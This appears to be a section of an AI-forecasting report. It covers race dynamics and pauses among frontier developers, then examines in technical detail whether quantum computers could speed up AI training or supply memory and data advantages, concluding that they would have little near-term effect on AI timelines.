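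In January Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why in a model of two firms. When the danger is high enough relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop eventually. If each finds out only after a long delay, each prefers to stop second, and both can end up racing forever because neither gains by stopping alone. Faster monitoring limits how far they go past the point where they should have stopped, but when trust is low enough, neither ever stops. The model assumes that stopping is permanent, which puts the first firm to stop at a greater disadvantage than a temporary pause would.

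Every new developer near the frontier is another one to monitor and trust. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt but acknowledges that monitoring compliance could leak sensitive information. Such a leak would leave followers closer to the leader when the halt ended.

### Which forecasts include followers

Most forecasts of a date consider one leading developer. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) simulates the compute and labour of a single project. Lifland and colleagues explain that the AI Futures Project's November forecasts rest mainly on METR's estimate that one company, Anthropic, is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending alone. Cotra's model and the Direct Approach estimate when the largest training run will be big enough, regardless of who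 carries it out. *GATE* (2025) models investment and automation across the whole economy.

Models that include followers usually don't estimate how those followers affect the date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses the distribution of compute among developers to predict a number of models rather than a date. A RAND model tracks the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware between two competing economies to determine when a temporary lead becomes lasting. Gan models how long the last stage takes once it has begun. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* include both dates and named rivals, but they are scenarios, so a reader can't change the follower's lag and see how the date moves.

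If nobody slows down deliberately, a forecaster can use a forecast based only on the leading developer. To allow for a pause by the leader, the forecaster can add the time by which the next developer trails. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance that American companies alone pause for two years, and thinks China is 10 months behind and moving at the same pace. A pause would then delay the date by only 10 months, because China would get there before the pause ended, so the average delay is 0.3 × 10, or 3 months. Ignoring China would give 0.3 × 24, or about 7 months.

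## Testing whether a quantum computer could train AI models faster

A quantum computer might speed up AI training by doing part of the computation in far fewer steps. Since 2008, researchers have published many quantum algorithms for machine learning. In theory, a few of them need exponentially fewer steps than any known method for ordinary ("classical") computers.

A quantum algorithm that needs fewer steps saves time only on problems larger than the crossover point. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US government workshop, therefore distinguishes algorithmic advantage from practical advantage, which requires a crossover point at a problem size of practical interest. The report considers quantum operations unlikely to become faster than classical ones, so the whole gain has to come from needing fewer of them.

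### Five checks on a claimed speed-up

A claim that a quantum algorithm would speed up training has to pass five checks:

1. Loading the data. Training data and model weights are ordinary numbers, and the computer has to turn them into amplitudes before a quantum algorithm can use them. If loading takes as many steps as the classical algorithm, the speed-up is gone.
2. Conditions on the problem. The fastest algorithms need special inputs, such as a matrix in which nearly every entry is zero.
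3. Reading out the answer. Measuring n qubits gives only n bits, so an answer spread over 2ⁿ amplitudes can take an enormous number of runs to extract.
4. Slow operations. Error correction makes each quantum operation far slower than its classical equivalent.
5. The classical competitor. The comparison should be with the best classical method for the same restricted task, running on many chips at once.

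*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) quantifies the data transfer and the slow operations. It compares one classical chip, Nvidia's A100, with a hypothetical quantum computer of 10,000 logical qubits, using assumptions that deliberately favour the quantum machine.

| Per second | One A100 | Future quantum computer | Classical advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in or out | 10,000 gigabits | 1 gigabit | 10⁴ |
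| 16-bit multiplications | 195 trillion | 10,500 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Simple logical operations | 5,000 trillion | 235,000 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |

The multiplication figure is so low because each multiplication takes 200 steps of 10 microseconds, and 10,000 logical qubits have room for only 21 multipliers.

### The missing quantum memory

Many quantum algorithms for machine learning assume a quantum random access memory, or QRAM, which would let the computer look up many entries of a data set in superposition with about as much work as a single lookup. Ordinary memory operates only a few of its switches for each lookup. In a quantum lookup the address is a superposition, so the controller can't operate only the relevant switches and has to apply a gate to all of them. A lookup in a memory with n entries then takes about n operations. At 1 gigabit per second, each lookup over the 14.8 trillion tokens that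 DeepSeek-V3 trained on would take nearly three days.

In *QRAM*, Jaques and Rattew (2023) call a quantum memory active if something outside it has to control every query. The hardware needed for that control could instead run a parallel classical algorithm, often just as fast. They prove that most of the theoretical quantum advantage in linear algebra disappears with an active QRAM. *From Bits to Qubits* (2026) counts resources the same way but says an active memory might still be useful if it needed very few resources per entry.

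The alternative is a passive QRAM, which would route queries without external control. Jaques and Rattew thought a scalable, low-energy one unlikely with the designs they knew. Jain, Dalzell and Hann, of Amazon's quantum computing centre, published a blueprint for one in *Scalable Passive QRAM* (October 2026). Its energy use per query would grow only with the logarithm of the memory's size. They estimate that one large silicon wafer could hold about 500 megabytes. DeepSeek-V3's training text, at two bytes per token, would fill almost 60,000 such wafers.

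Nobody has built such a device. Recent experiments with active designs have stored four to eight bits. Using the passive memory in an error-corrected computation would still take classical work proportional to the memory's size, so Jain and colleagues say they haven't yet justified the usual assumption that QRAM takes few resources.

### Grover's algorithm and the crossover point

Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm is the most widely applicable quantum speed-up. It finds one right answer among X possibilities with about √X checks, while a classical computer needs X/2 on average. The quantum computer starts with an equal superposition of all the possibilities, so each has an amplitude of 1/√X. In each round, a check flips the sign of the right answer's amplitude, and a second operation then reflects every amplitude about the average. This raises the right answer's amplitude by about 2/√X.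 After roughly 0.8 × √X rounds, a measurement almost certainly gives the right answer. With a million possibilities, that is about 785 rounds instead of 500,000 checks.

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, work out when such a saving outweighs slow operations. Suppose the quantum algorithm needs M checks and the classical one Mᵏ, so that k is 2 for Grover. A check takes time t_Q on the quantum computer and t_C on a classical processor, and S processors share the classical work. Then

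quantum time = M × t_Q,

classical time = Mᵏ × t_C / S.

The two are equal at the crossover point, M = (S × t_Q / t_C)^(1/(k−1)). The time to reach it is M × t_Q, which for Grover's algorithm (k = 2) is S × t_Q² / t_C.

The researchers assume a very simple check that takes only 100 Toffoli gates (a basic logical operation on three qubits). With the surface code, each gate needs about 165 rounds of error correction at a microsecond per round. Each gate therefore takes about 170 microseconds, and the whole check takes 17 milliseconds (t_Q). A single classical core does the same check in about 33 nanoseconds. The crossover time is then 0.017² / (3.3 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 8,800 seconds, or 2.4 hours.

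A quantum computer will probably need thousands of classical cores just to process its error checks, and a search is easy to divide among that many cores. Against 3,000 cores, the crossover time is about ten months.

| Speed-up | Against 1 core | Against 1,000 cores | Against 1 million cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (k = 2) | 2.4 hours | 100 days | 280 years |
| Cubic (k = 3) | 12 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 3.4 hours |
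| Quartic (k = 4) | 1.4 seconds | 14 seconds | 2.3 minutes |

Real checks are more complicated. For simulated annealing, a common optimisation method, Babbush and colleagues estimate that each check takes 440 milliseconds on a quantum computer (t_Q) and 7 nanoseconds on a classical core (t_C). With a quadratic speed-up, the quantum computer would have to run for 320 days to overtake one core and 880,000 years to overtake a million. With a quartic speed-up, which nobody expects for this problem, it would overtake a million cores in under five hours.

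Faster error correction would greatly shorten the crossover time for a quadratic speed-up, which grows with the square of t_Q. Gates 100 times faster would cut the 100 days in the table to 15 minutes, and the matching figure for annealing from 880 years to 32 days. The case against Grover's algorithm therefore depends partly on how slow error correction is now, though the researchers think a thousandfold improvement would take a major breakthrough.

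Hoefler and colleagues allow two weeks of running time and calculate how many operations each check can contain if the quantum computer is to be faster than a classical one. For a quadratic speed-up, the limit is 0.2 of one 16-bit multiplication. It rises to 45,800 multiplications for a cubic speed-up and 2.8 million for a quartic one.

One natural use of Grover's algorithm in AI development would be choosing hyperparameters, the settings of a training run such as the size of each update. Each check would be a whole training run. Even the small models that Patel and Han trained to compare data with algorithms took up to 10¹⁹ operations each, far more than the allowance of 0.2 operations per check.

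Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) surveyed the quantum algorithms that might help with deep learning in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* and reached a similar result. They estimate that a quantum computer is at a 10¹³-fold disadvantage for the same money. Slower gates account for a factor of 10³, error correction for 10², and the greater parallel processing per dollar on graphics chips for 10⁸. Grover's algorithm therefore gives an advantage only when the number of possibilities to search, X, is greater than 10²⁶, the point at which 10¹³ × √X equals X. For hyperparameters, they put the threshold at 10²⁴ experiments, and the largest search they know of had several hundred. Grover's algorithm also fails easily when the check it relies on is noisy, and the measured error of a training run often is.

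The same overhead rules out using a quantum computer for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps with the standard classical method and about n² with a quantum method. With a 10¹³-fold slowdown, the quantum method becomes faster only when the matrices are more than 10¹³ entries wide. Meta's Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight model, has a width of about 16,000.

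### Solving linear equations with HHL

Exponential speed-ups can overcome slow operations at much smaller sizes. The most important one for machine learning is in Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008), *Quantum algorithm for solving linear systems of equations*, and researchers call it HHL after its inventors. It concerns the problem Ax = b, where A is a known n × n matrix, b is a known list of n numbers and x is the unknown list. A classical computer needs n² steps just to read a full matrix and n steps to write down x. HHL's running time grows roughly as

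log(n) × κ × s / ε,

where s is the number of nonzero entries in each row of A, ε is the allowed error, and κ is the condition number, the ratio between A's largest and smallest eigenvalues.

A matrix stretches some lists of numbers without changing their direction, and the factor by which it stretches each one is called an eigenvalue. Any b is a mixture of such lists, so solving the equations means dividing each part of the mixture by its eigenvalue. HHL stores b in the amplitudes of log₂ n qubits, so 40 qubits can hold a trillion entries. It then applies an operation built from A that makes each part rotate at a rate set by its eigenvalue, and records the rate in extra qubits. Finally, it divides each part by its eigenvalue and erases the record, which leaves amplitudes proportional to x.

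In *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* (published in *Nature Physics* in 2015 as *Read the fine print*), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists four conditions for this algorithm to be useful. The computer must be able to load b quickly. A must be sparse, or otherwise structured so that it is quick to apply. The condition number must be small, because the running time grows with it. And the user must need only a summary of x, such as the positions of its largest entries, because learning any particular entry generally means repeating the algorithm about n times. If any of these requirements makes the number of steps grow as a power of n, the exponential speed-up disappears.

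Aaronson knew of one fully worked-out application, calculating how radio waves scatter off a smooth object. A short formula gives all the entries of A and b, so the computer needs no QRAM, and the engineer wants only one number as the result. Training a language model is nearly the opposite, because no formula generates the training text and the developer wants all the weights.

### Gradient descent as a linear system

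*Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to meet those conditions. It is the most direct attempt so far to speed up the training of ordinary neural networks. HHL can't directly carry out gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights step by step, because each adjustment depends nonlinearly on the weights.

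Carleman linearization rewrites nonlinear training updates as linear ones by treating the powers of a variable as separate unknowns. Take a single weight u that changes at each step to 0.9u + 0.1u². If y₁ stands for u and y₂ for u², the rule becomes 0.9y₁ + 0.1y₂, which is linear. The rule for y₂ involves u³ and u⁴, and the rules for those involve still higher powers, so the equations have to be cut off at some power. A network with N weights, cut off at third powers, has N + N² + N³ unknowns at each step. Stacking the equations for all the steps gives one linear system whose solution includes the weights at every step. For a million weights and 100 steps, the system has about 10²⁰ unknowns, but 67 qubits have enough amplitudes to hold them.

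HHL can then solve the system in time proportional to T, the number of steps, times a polynomial in log N and 1/ε. In less favourable cases, T² replaces T. Classical training takes time proportional to T × N, so for large models the speedup would be exponential in N.

The result holds only if the network and its weights are sparse, the steps are small and training is "dissipative", meaning that small errors shrink as training goes on. Starting with sparse weights also makes it possible to load them without QRAM. Liu and colleagues tested how realistic these conditions are by training an image-recognition network of 7 million parameters on ordinary computers, after removing all but the largest 10% of its weights. Their estimate of the error fell at first and then grew exponentially. They therefore suggest reading out the weights and loading them again every 100 steps, although this loses some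 accuracy. For a network of 103 million parameters, they checked only the starting conditions, which looked similar. They expect language models to behave the same way but didn't test one.

*Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Robust Training* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the idea to training models to resist deliberately misleading inputs. The method needs similar conditions, and the paper simulates it on a classifier with 60 parameters.

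### What the whole training pipeline would cost

Liu and colleagues showed how the computation required grows with model size, but not how large it is. *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, November 2026), from a group in Munich, estimates that amount, including the steps before and after the solver. The estimate covers 100 training steps, drops all terms above the third power and allows errors of 1%. The most favourable main case assumes that only 100 weights are nonzero, whatever the model's size.

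| Part of the process | Classical competitor | Parameters at crossover | Time at crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | A classical solver for the same equations | About 10³ | About 10⁹ seconds (30 years) |
| Solver with loading and readout | The same | About 10⁶ | About 10¹⁹ seconds |
| Whole pipeline | Ordinary gradient descent | About 10²¹ | Over 10²⁰ seconds |

The first crossover comes early because the quantum computer is compared with an inefficient classical method that nobody uses to train networks. That method solves the enlarged system, which has N³ unknowns.

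Readout accounts for nearly all of the next increase. Each measurement destroys the quantum state, so every sample needs a new run of the solver. Recovering r weights to within an error of ε takes about r³/ε² runs, or 10¹⁰ runs for 100 weights and a 1% error. Multiplying the solver's 10⁹ seconds by that number gives the 10¹⁹ seconds in the table.

Only the last row compares the quantum method with ordinary training, and there the exponential advantage disappears. To set up the linear system, a classical computer has to calculate the gradient, which takes time proportional to the number of parameters, as gradient descent does. The quantum method needs one gradient for the whole stretch of training and gradient descent needs 100, so the saving could never exceed about 100-fold, even for an infinitely large model.

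The crossover is far out of reach. A model with 10²¹ parameters would be more than 300 million times the size of Kimi K3, and all but 100 of its weights would be set to zero. The 10²⁰ seconds are over 200 times the age of the universe.

Less extreme sparsity makes a quantum advantage harder to reach, because the combined running time of the solver and readout grows with the fifth power of the number of nonzero weights. With 10,000 nonzero weights, the crossover for the solver with readout moves to 10⁸ parameters and 10²⁹ seconds. If 10% of the weights are nonzero, as in Liu's tests, neither the solver with readout nor the whole pipeline ever reaches a crossover. For a quantum advantage to last as models grow, the number of nonzero weights would have to increase more slowly than the fifth root of model size.

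Several assumptions favour the quantum computer. The classical machine does only 10⁹ operations per second, whereas one H100 at 30% of its peak does 3 × 10¹⁴. A quantum gate takes 10 nanoseconds, but Babbush's team expects a Toffoli gate to take 170 microseconds. Wolf and colleagues leave out the resources needed to make magic states, although preparing these special qubits usually takes more resources than any other part of an error-corrected computation. They don't count runs whose measurement lands in the wrong part of the solution, and they assume that training is dissipative, which it mostly isn't for real networks. The quantum method also returns only 100 weights, while gradient descent returns all of them.

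Wolf and colleagues' choice of solver puts the quantum computer at a disadvantage. They used an older one whose running time grows as κ²/ε², because it is the only one with a published estimate that includes error correction. Liu's proposal relies on a newer solver whose running time grows roughly as κ × log(1/ε). With κ at 202 and an error of 1%, the newer solver would be about 400,000 times faster, ignoring constants. The crossover for the whole pipeline would then fall to around 10¹⁵ parameters and several million years. But replacing the slow classical machine with a single H100 would make gradient descent 300,000 times faster and cancel nearly all of that gain.

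Developers could also divide either the classical or the quantum work among many machines, so the times in the table are not predictions. They already do this routinely with classical computers. Dividing a quantum solver's work is still a research problem, though separate quantum computers could at least share the 10¹⁰ readout runs.

### Quantum neural networks

The proposals so far use a quantum computer to train an ordinary network. Another approach trains a quantum circuit, called a quantum neural network, instead. Its parameters are the settings of the circuit's gates, which a classical computer adjusts step by step based on measurements of the circuit.

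Training such a circuit is often very hard because of barren plateaus, regions where adjusting the settings in any direction barely changes the error. In many designs, the typical gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. If it halves with each added qubit, the number of measurements needed to detect it quadruples, reaching about 10³⁰ at 50 qubits.

Designers can avoid barren plateaus by using shallower or more structured circuits, but classical computers can often simulate those. A central unsolved problem of the field, according to *Quantum Deep Learning* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is the trade-off between what a circuit can represent, how easily it trains and how easily a classical computer can simulate it. This trade-off may not apply to every design. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026), a review from Google,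 cites a family of quantum models that researchers have proved to be both trainable and beyond classical computers.

Gundlach and colleagues note that benchmark studies have found little or no advantage for quantum neural networks. But people developed modern machine learning largely by trying things out, and nobody can yet try a large quantum network, so these benchmarks are weaker evidence than the resource estimates for Grover and HHL.

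### When a classical algorithm catches up

Some exponential speed-ups have disappeared because someone found a better classical algorithm. Researchers call this dequantization. In the best-known results, from 2018, Ewin Tang found classical algorithms for principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a data set, and for a form of clustering. These algorithms are only polynomially slower than quantum algorithms that had seemed exponentially faster than any classical algorithm.

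The trick was to give both computers the same access to the data. A quantum algorithm that can quickly load a list of numbers as amplitudes usually relies on a data structure that also lets a classical computer sample entries at random, favoring larger ones. For many problems, a modest number of these samples is enough. Aaronson's essay gives the simple example of a 2013 quantum algorithm that decides which of two groups a data point belongs to in about log(mn)/ε steps, given m examples with n numbers each. If the numbers are similar enough in size for the quantum computer to load them easily, a classical computer using random sampling takes about log(mn)/ε² steps, which is at most quadratically slower.

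Liu and colleagues argue that their proposal is safe from this, because a classical method that efficiently solved every nonlinear dissipative equation of the kind they use could also efficiently do anything a quantum computer can, including factoring large numbers. But that argument concerns the hardest equations of this kind, and the equations that come up in training a real network might be much easier.

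### Which limits are proved

Some of the obstacles are proven mathematical limits, so no future invention will remove them. No quantum algorithm can give more than the quadratic speed-up of Grover's algorithm on an unstructured search. For unstructured problems more generally, Hoefler and colleagues cite a proof that the speed-up is at most quartic. *Quantum differential equation solvers* (2022) includes a proof that the computation needed by any general quantum solver for linear equations grows at least in proportion to the condition number. Reading out all N weights from a quantum state with error ε takes at least on the order of N/ε² copies of the state, whatever the measurement method. For a trillion weights and an error of 1%, that is around 10¹⁶ copies, each requiring a separate run.

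Other obstacles only reflect what people know how to do today. Nobody has proved that error-corrected gates must be slow, that a useful QRAM is impossible or that every way of setting up the linear system needs a full classical gradient. Wolf and colleagues point out that if a network is regular enough, the quantum computer might be able to generate the matrix entries as it needs them, though nobody knows how to do this for networks in general.

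Quantum linear-system solvers have already improved a great deal. Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015), in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations*, reduced the dependence on precision from a power of 1/ε to a power of log(1/ε), and *An Optimal Quantum Linear Systems Algorithm* (2026) continues that work. But better solvers don't make it faster to compute the gradient or read out the weights.

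Most experts believe that quantum computers are exponentially faster than classical ones on some problems, but nobody has proved it. If they are, HHL is exponentially faster on some linear systems, because Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd showed that any quantum algorithm can be rewritten as a linear system for HHL to solve. These systems are highly artificial and don't resemble neural network training.

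No one has proved that quantum computers can't train neural networks much faster. An algorithm that did so would probably need at least a cubic speed-up, an input that is small or can be computed from a formula, and an answer short enough to read out. Hoefler and colleagues find the best candidates for quantum speed-ups in chemistry and materials science, where a few numbers can define a very hard problem. Training doesn't meet the input or output requirement, because it uses trillions of tokens to produce trillions of weights. A quantum computer might still help AI without speeding up training, by saving memory or supplying new data. Gundlach and colleagues are pessimistic only about the next decade or two, partly because researchers with large, reliable quantum computers could discover algorithms by experiment, which they can't do today.

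## Assessing quantum advantages in memory and in data

Even if quantum computers never speed up training, they could help a machine learn from more data than its memory can hold, or produce data that no other machine can. The strongest result so far concerns memory. In April, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026, *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*) proved that a small quantum computer can do some standard learning tasks for which a classical computer needs exponentially more memory. The proof assumes only that quantum mechanics is correct, and doesn't rely on any conjecture about which problems are hard.

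### Building an oracle from a stream of samples

Many quantum algorithms query an oracle, an operation that looks up data in superposition. A QRAM would provide one by storing the whole data set. Zhao and colleagues' method, quantum oracle sketching, builds an approximate oracle from samples as they arrive, without storing them.

In the simplest case there are N items, each with a label of 0 or 1, and the oracle has to reverse the sign of the amplitude of every item labelled 1. An amplitude is a complex number, which works like an arrow that can point in any direction, so half a turn reverses its sign. The computer makes the half-turn in many small steps:

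1. It receives a random item with its label.
2. If the label is 1, it turns that item's amplitude by 180° × N/M, where M is the total number of samples.
3. It discards the sample and takes the next one.

Each item comes up about M/N times, so the small turns add up to about 180°. With 1,000 items and a million samples, each turn is 0.18° and each item comes up about 1,000 times, give or take 32. The total is then typically within 6° of 180°.

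Random operations usually scramble a quantum state. In general the error would grow as N²/M, and the method would need so many samples that the advantage disappeared. Here it grows only as N/M, because the turns for different items act on different amplitudes and their errors don't build up. An algorithm that queries the oracle Q times needs fresh samples for each query, and each query must be Q times as accurate. The total is therefore about

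M ≈ N × Q² / ε,

where ε is the acceptable error. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can improve on the factor of Q².

To classify film reviews, the quantum computer receives one review at a time as a list of word counts. It sketches the operations that a quantum linear-system solver needs, and the solver produces a state whose amplitudes are the classifier's weights. Reading out all the weights would take far too many runs, so the researchers use classical shadows. They measure many copies of the state in randomly chosen ways, and an ordinary computer later uses the results to estimate many of the state's properties. Their version preserves signs because a review's label, positive or negative, depends on the sign of its score. The result is a small classical model that can label new reviews without the quantum computer.

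### The classification theorem

The classifier gives each of D features a weight, adds up the weighted features of an item and uses the sign of the sum as the label. For N items, and ignoring logarithmic factors in the number of samples, the theorem states:

- with about N samples, a quantum computer of size poly(log D) can do the task;
- with the same number of samples, a classical computer of size O(D^0.99) can't.

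Here poly(log D) means some fixed power of the logarithm of D, and any other constant below 1 could replace 0.99. With a trillion features, log₂ D is about 40, while D^0.99 is about 760 billion. The researchers proved similar results for solving linear equations and for principal component analysis.

The classical limit comes from counting bits. Suppose a learner can extract useful information only by combining each block of N samples with the next. With S bits of memory, it carries at most S bits from one block to the next, so after M samples it has gathered at most about S × M/N. If the problem requires Q_C bits, then S must be at least Q_C × N/M. Setting M to N × Q², the number of samples the quantum computer uses, gives

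S ≥ Q_C / Q².

For some problems Q is a small constant and Q_C is nearly N, so a classical machine needs almost enough memory to store everything.

The theorem applies only when most entries in the data are zero, the equations are well-conditioned, and the item being classified isn't too close to the boundary between the two labels. The classical limit also comes from specially constructed data. Zhao and colleagues reply that an algorithm that works on all data of this kind must also work on the hard cases. But an algorithm for classifying film reviews only needs to work on film reviews, and the theorem doesn't rule out a small classical algorithm that does.

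### The tests on film reviews and blood cells

For evidence about real data, the researchers used film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and measurements of gene activity (RNA) in individual blood cells. They counted the quantum computer's memory with a formula:

qubits = 2 × log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 4,

where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column of the data, and each logarithm is rounded up. For example, 50,000 reviews with 100,000 different words, the commonest of which appears in 30,000 reviews, would need 55. Doubling all three numbers would add only three.

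Zhao and colleagues report that fewer than 60 logical qubits could match classical methods that use four to six orders of magnitude more memory. The saving is six orders of magnitude over methods that store the whole data set, and four over streaming methods, which, like the quantum method, discard each sample after use. In a more cautious comparison in an appendix, every streaming method they tested needed more than 10,000 stored numbers to match the quantum result on these data sets, which guarantees only about a 170-fold saving.

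The classical requirements are small in any case. Six orders of magnitude more than 60 is 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which fits easily on a phone.

The researchers calculated the solution classically, without running the algorithm on a quantum computer or simulating the full circuit. They could do this because they had proved that the algorithm converges to the exact solution, and they assumed that the quantum computer would have as many samples as it needed. They admit that this number could be very large. One simple estimate is 10⁸ passes through the data, compared with tens of passes for a classical streaming method. They think this estimate may be far too high, because a correct label doesn't require an accurate solution. If each review took a millisecond, enough time for about six Toffoli gates at the speed Babbush's team expects, 10⁸ passes through 50,000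 reviews would take 160 years. Someone would also have to store the reviews to supply them 10⁸ times.

*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) works out circuits for a small example. In a simulation with 32 artificial DNA sequences, the method matched a sequence to a relative 99% of the time using half as many samples as there were data points. But even for eight shorter sequences, which fit in nine qubits, the circuit built from 1,024 samples had about 400,000 two-qubit gates. Current quantum computers generally can't accept new data in the middle of a calculation, so Markidis also had to compile the samples into the circuit beforehand, which gives up the proved memory advantage.

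*On the Optimality and Generalization of Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026), a preprint from QDR Labs, also criticises how Zhao and colleagues counted resources for the 60-qubit figure, but argues that the method needs fewer samples when a few items are very common, as a few words are in ordinary text.

### Whether this kind of memory limits language models

The newsletter post *Quantum advantage on classical data* points out that the exponential memory saving applies to streaming algorithms for linear classifiers and principal components, not to deep networks. This limits the saving's importance for AI, even though memory is scarce and expensive.

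Training a language model is already a streaming process, because the chips don't need a batch of text again once they have updated the weights. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens take up about 30 terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a few hard drives. The chips do have to hold the model, which commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter during training, for the weight itself, its gradient, a more precise copy and two running averages. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so it would need about 11 terabytes, or 7% of the memory on the 2,048 chips that trained it. Intermediate results also take up memory, but developers can recalculate many of them instead of storing them. Developers need thousands of chips mainly for their speed rather than their memory.

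Quantum oracle sketching wouldn't reduce the amount of arithmetic either. At a millisecond per token, feeding DeepSeek-V3's training tokens to a quantum computer once would take 470 years.

Quantum memory would have a limited effect on the forecast date even in an impossibly good case. Memory makes up 63% of an AI chip's component cost, so if free quantum memory replaced all of it, the same money would buy at most 2.7 times as many chips. With effective compute growing 20-fold a year, that one-time gain equals four months of growth.

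Tomašev and colleagues suggest another use, in which a module of fewer than 300 logical qubits records everything a language model ever processes. They acknowledge that the module would limit which questions one could ask and how often. These limits are severe because measuring 300 qubits yields at most 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, and destroys the recording. The module might answer one carefully chosen question about all the text the model has processed, but it couldn't replace a searchable archive.

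Haimeng Zhao similarly concedes in Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* that the results don't yet imply immediate usefulness for large language models. He compares quantum AI today to machine learning before deep learning, when researchers relied on methods they could analyse because they lacked the computing power to experiment. He may be right, but the comparison isn't evidence that a quantum version of deep learning exists.

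### Learning from quantum experiments

The advantage is much clearer when the data are quantum states, such as those from a material or a sensor. In an ordinary experiment, a scientist measures each copy of a state separately, and each measurement reveals some properties and destroys information about others. A quantum computer could store several copies and measure them together.

Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2021) proved in *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* that measuring copies of a quantum state jointly can take exponentially fewer experiments than measuring them separately. In one task, an n-qubit state contains an unknown pattern of correlations. After the measurements, the learner is given two possible patterns and has to choose the right one. Measuring copies separately takes on the order of 2ⁿ experiments, but measuring them in pairs takes a constant number, because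 a joint measurement reveals something about every possible pattern at once.

They tested this on Google's Sycamore processor with states of up to 20 qubits, using up to 40 qubits to hold two copies of each state. They interpreted the measurements with a classical neural network trained on simulations of smaller states. Despite the processor's noise, the network reached 70% accuracy with far fewer experiments than the proven minimum for measuring each copy separately.

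Huang and colleagues also proved an exponential advantage for principal component analysis of an unknown quantum state. Tang's classical algorithm for principal component analysis doesn't remove this advantage, because it has to look up precise entries of a matrix, and learning those entries for an unknown state would take exponentially many measurements.

In these tests the processor prepared the states itself. A useful version would have to transfer states from a sensor or another quantum system into the computer without destroying them, which is still difficult. Tomašev and colleagues say it remains unclear which practical problems would benefit from the known exponential advantages. This advantage doesn't apply to text, code and images, because they are classical data.

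### Generative quantum models

A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data, as a language model does with text. In *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*, Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2025) found a family of quantum circuits that can learn to generate strings of bits that classical computers probably can't.

Each circuit takes a string of bits as input and produces another at random. The more zeros in the input, the harder it is for a classical computer to imitate the output. The training data include outputs for inputs with different numbers of zeros, and a classical computer can use these data to work out the circuit's settings piece by piece, without running into barren plateaus. Generating outputs for the all-zero input then requires a quantum computer. The researchers demonstrated this on a 68-qubit processor, using a mapping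 that lets it stand in for a much wider but shallower circuit of up to 816 qubits.

Unlike the memory theorem, this result depends on standard but unproved conjectures about what classical computers can't do. The training data also came from quantum circuits of the same kind, which guaranteed that a quantum model would fit the data. Nobody knows whether any natural data set has this structure.

Even if one did, the method wouldn't reduce the cost of training, which already happens on a classical computer. The quantum computer is needed afterwards, every time someone uses the model. For a company serving a billion people, a slow and scarce machine would be least practical at this stage.

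### Training data from quantum simulations

A quantum computer could also calculate molecular properties that classical methods get wrong, and a classical model could learn from the results. The quantum computer would then be needed only to produce the data. Tomašev and colleagues suspect that this is how quantum computing will first have a real effect on AI. Researchers have shown in theory that such data can let classical models solve some problems otherwise too hard for classical computers, though others, such as factoring, probably stay hard.

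Do, Yoshida and colleagues (2026), in *From sparse quantum-computing data to atomistic simulation with universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, started with a neural network that predicts the energy of any arrangement of atoms. It had been trained on data from density functional theory, a fast but approximate method. They trained it further on 26 energies from three chemical systems, which they had calculated partly on a quantum computer in Osaka.

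The results were mixed. For a reaction inside a carbon nanotube, the predicted energy barrier fell from 40.4 to 29.8 kilocalories per mole, much closer to the reference value of 25.0. But the predicted energy of the product rose from 18.5 to 23.4, further from the reference value of 11.2. Predictions of how water sticks to a porous material improved with only 14 new energies, and the model also learned carbon monoxide's preferred position on a metal nanoparticle.

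This shows that a few accurate energies can improve a large model, but not that a quantum computer had to supply them. The quantum part of each calculation involved at most four electrons in four orbitals. Ignoring symmetry, there are only 36 ways to arrange two electrons of each spin in four orbitals, so a classical computer can solve this part instantly. Classical calculations then supplied the rest of the accuracy.

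Do and colleagues expect quantum computers to produce such data slowly even with error correction. They cite an estimate that a future machine could calculate the lowest energy of the FeMo cofactor, a famously difficult cluster of atoms, in under a day. At one energy a day, a machine would produce 365 a year, but a simulation of moving atoms can need millions or billions. The classical model would therefore have to do nearly all the calculations, and the quantum results would correct it where it matters most.

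### General AI or particular sciences

An Automated Coder needs to write software, and a Superhuman AI Researcher also needs to choose and interpret experiments on AI models. Neither depends on quantum states or unusually accurate molecular energies, so the best estimate is that these quantum advantages have no effect on forecasts of either in the next few years.

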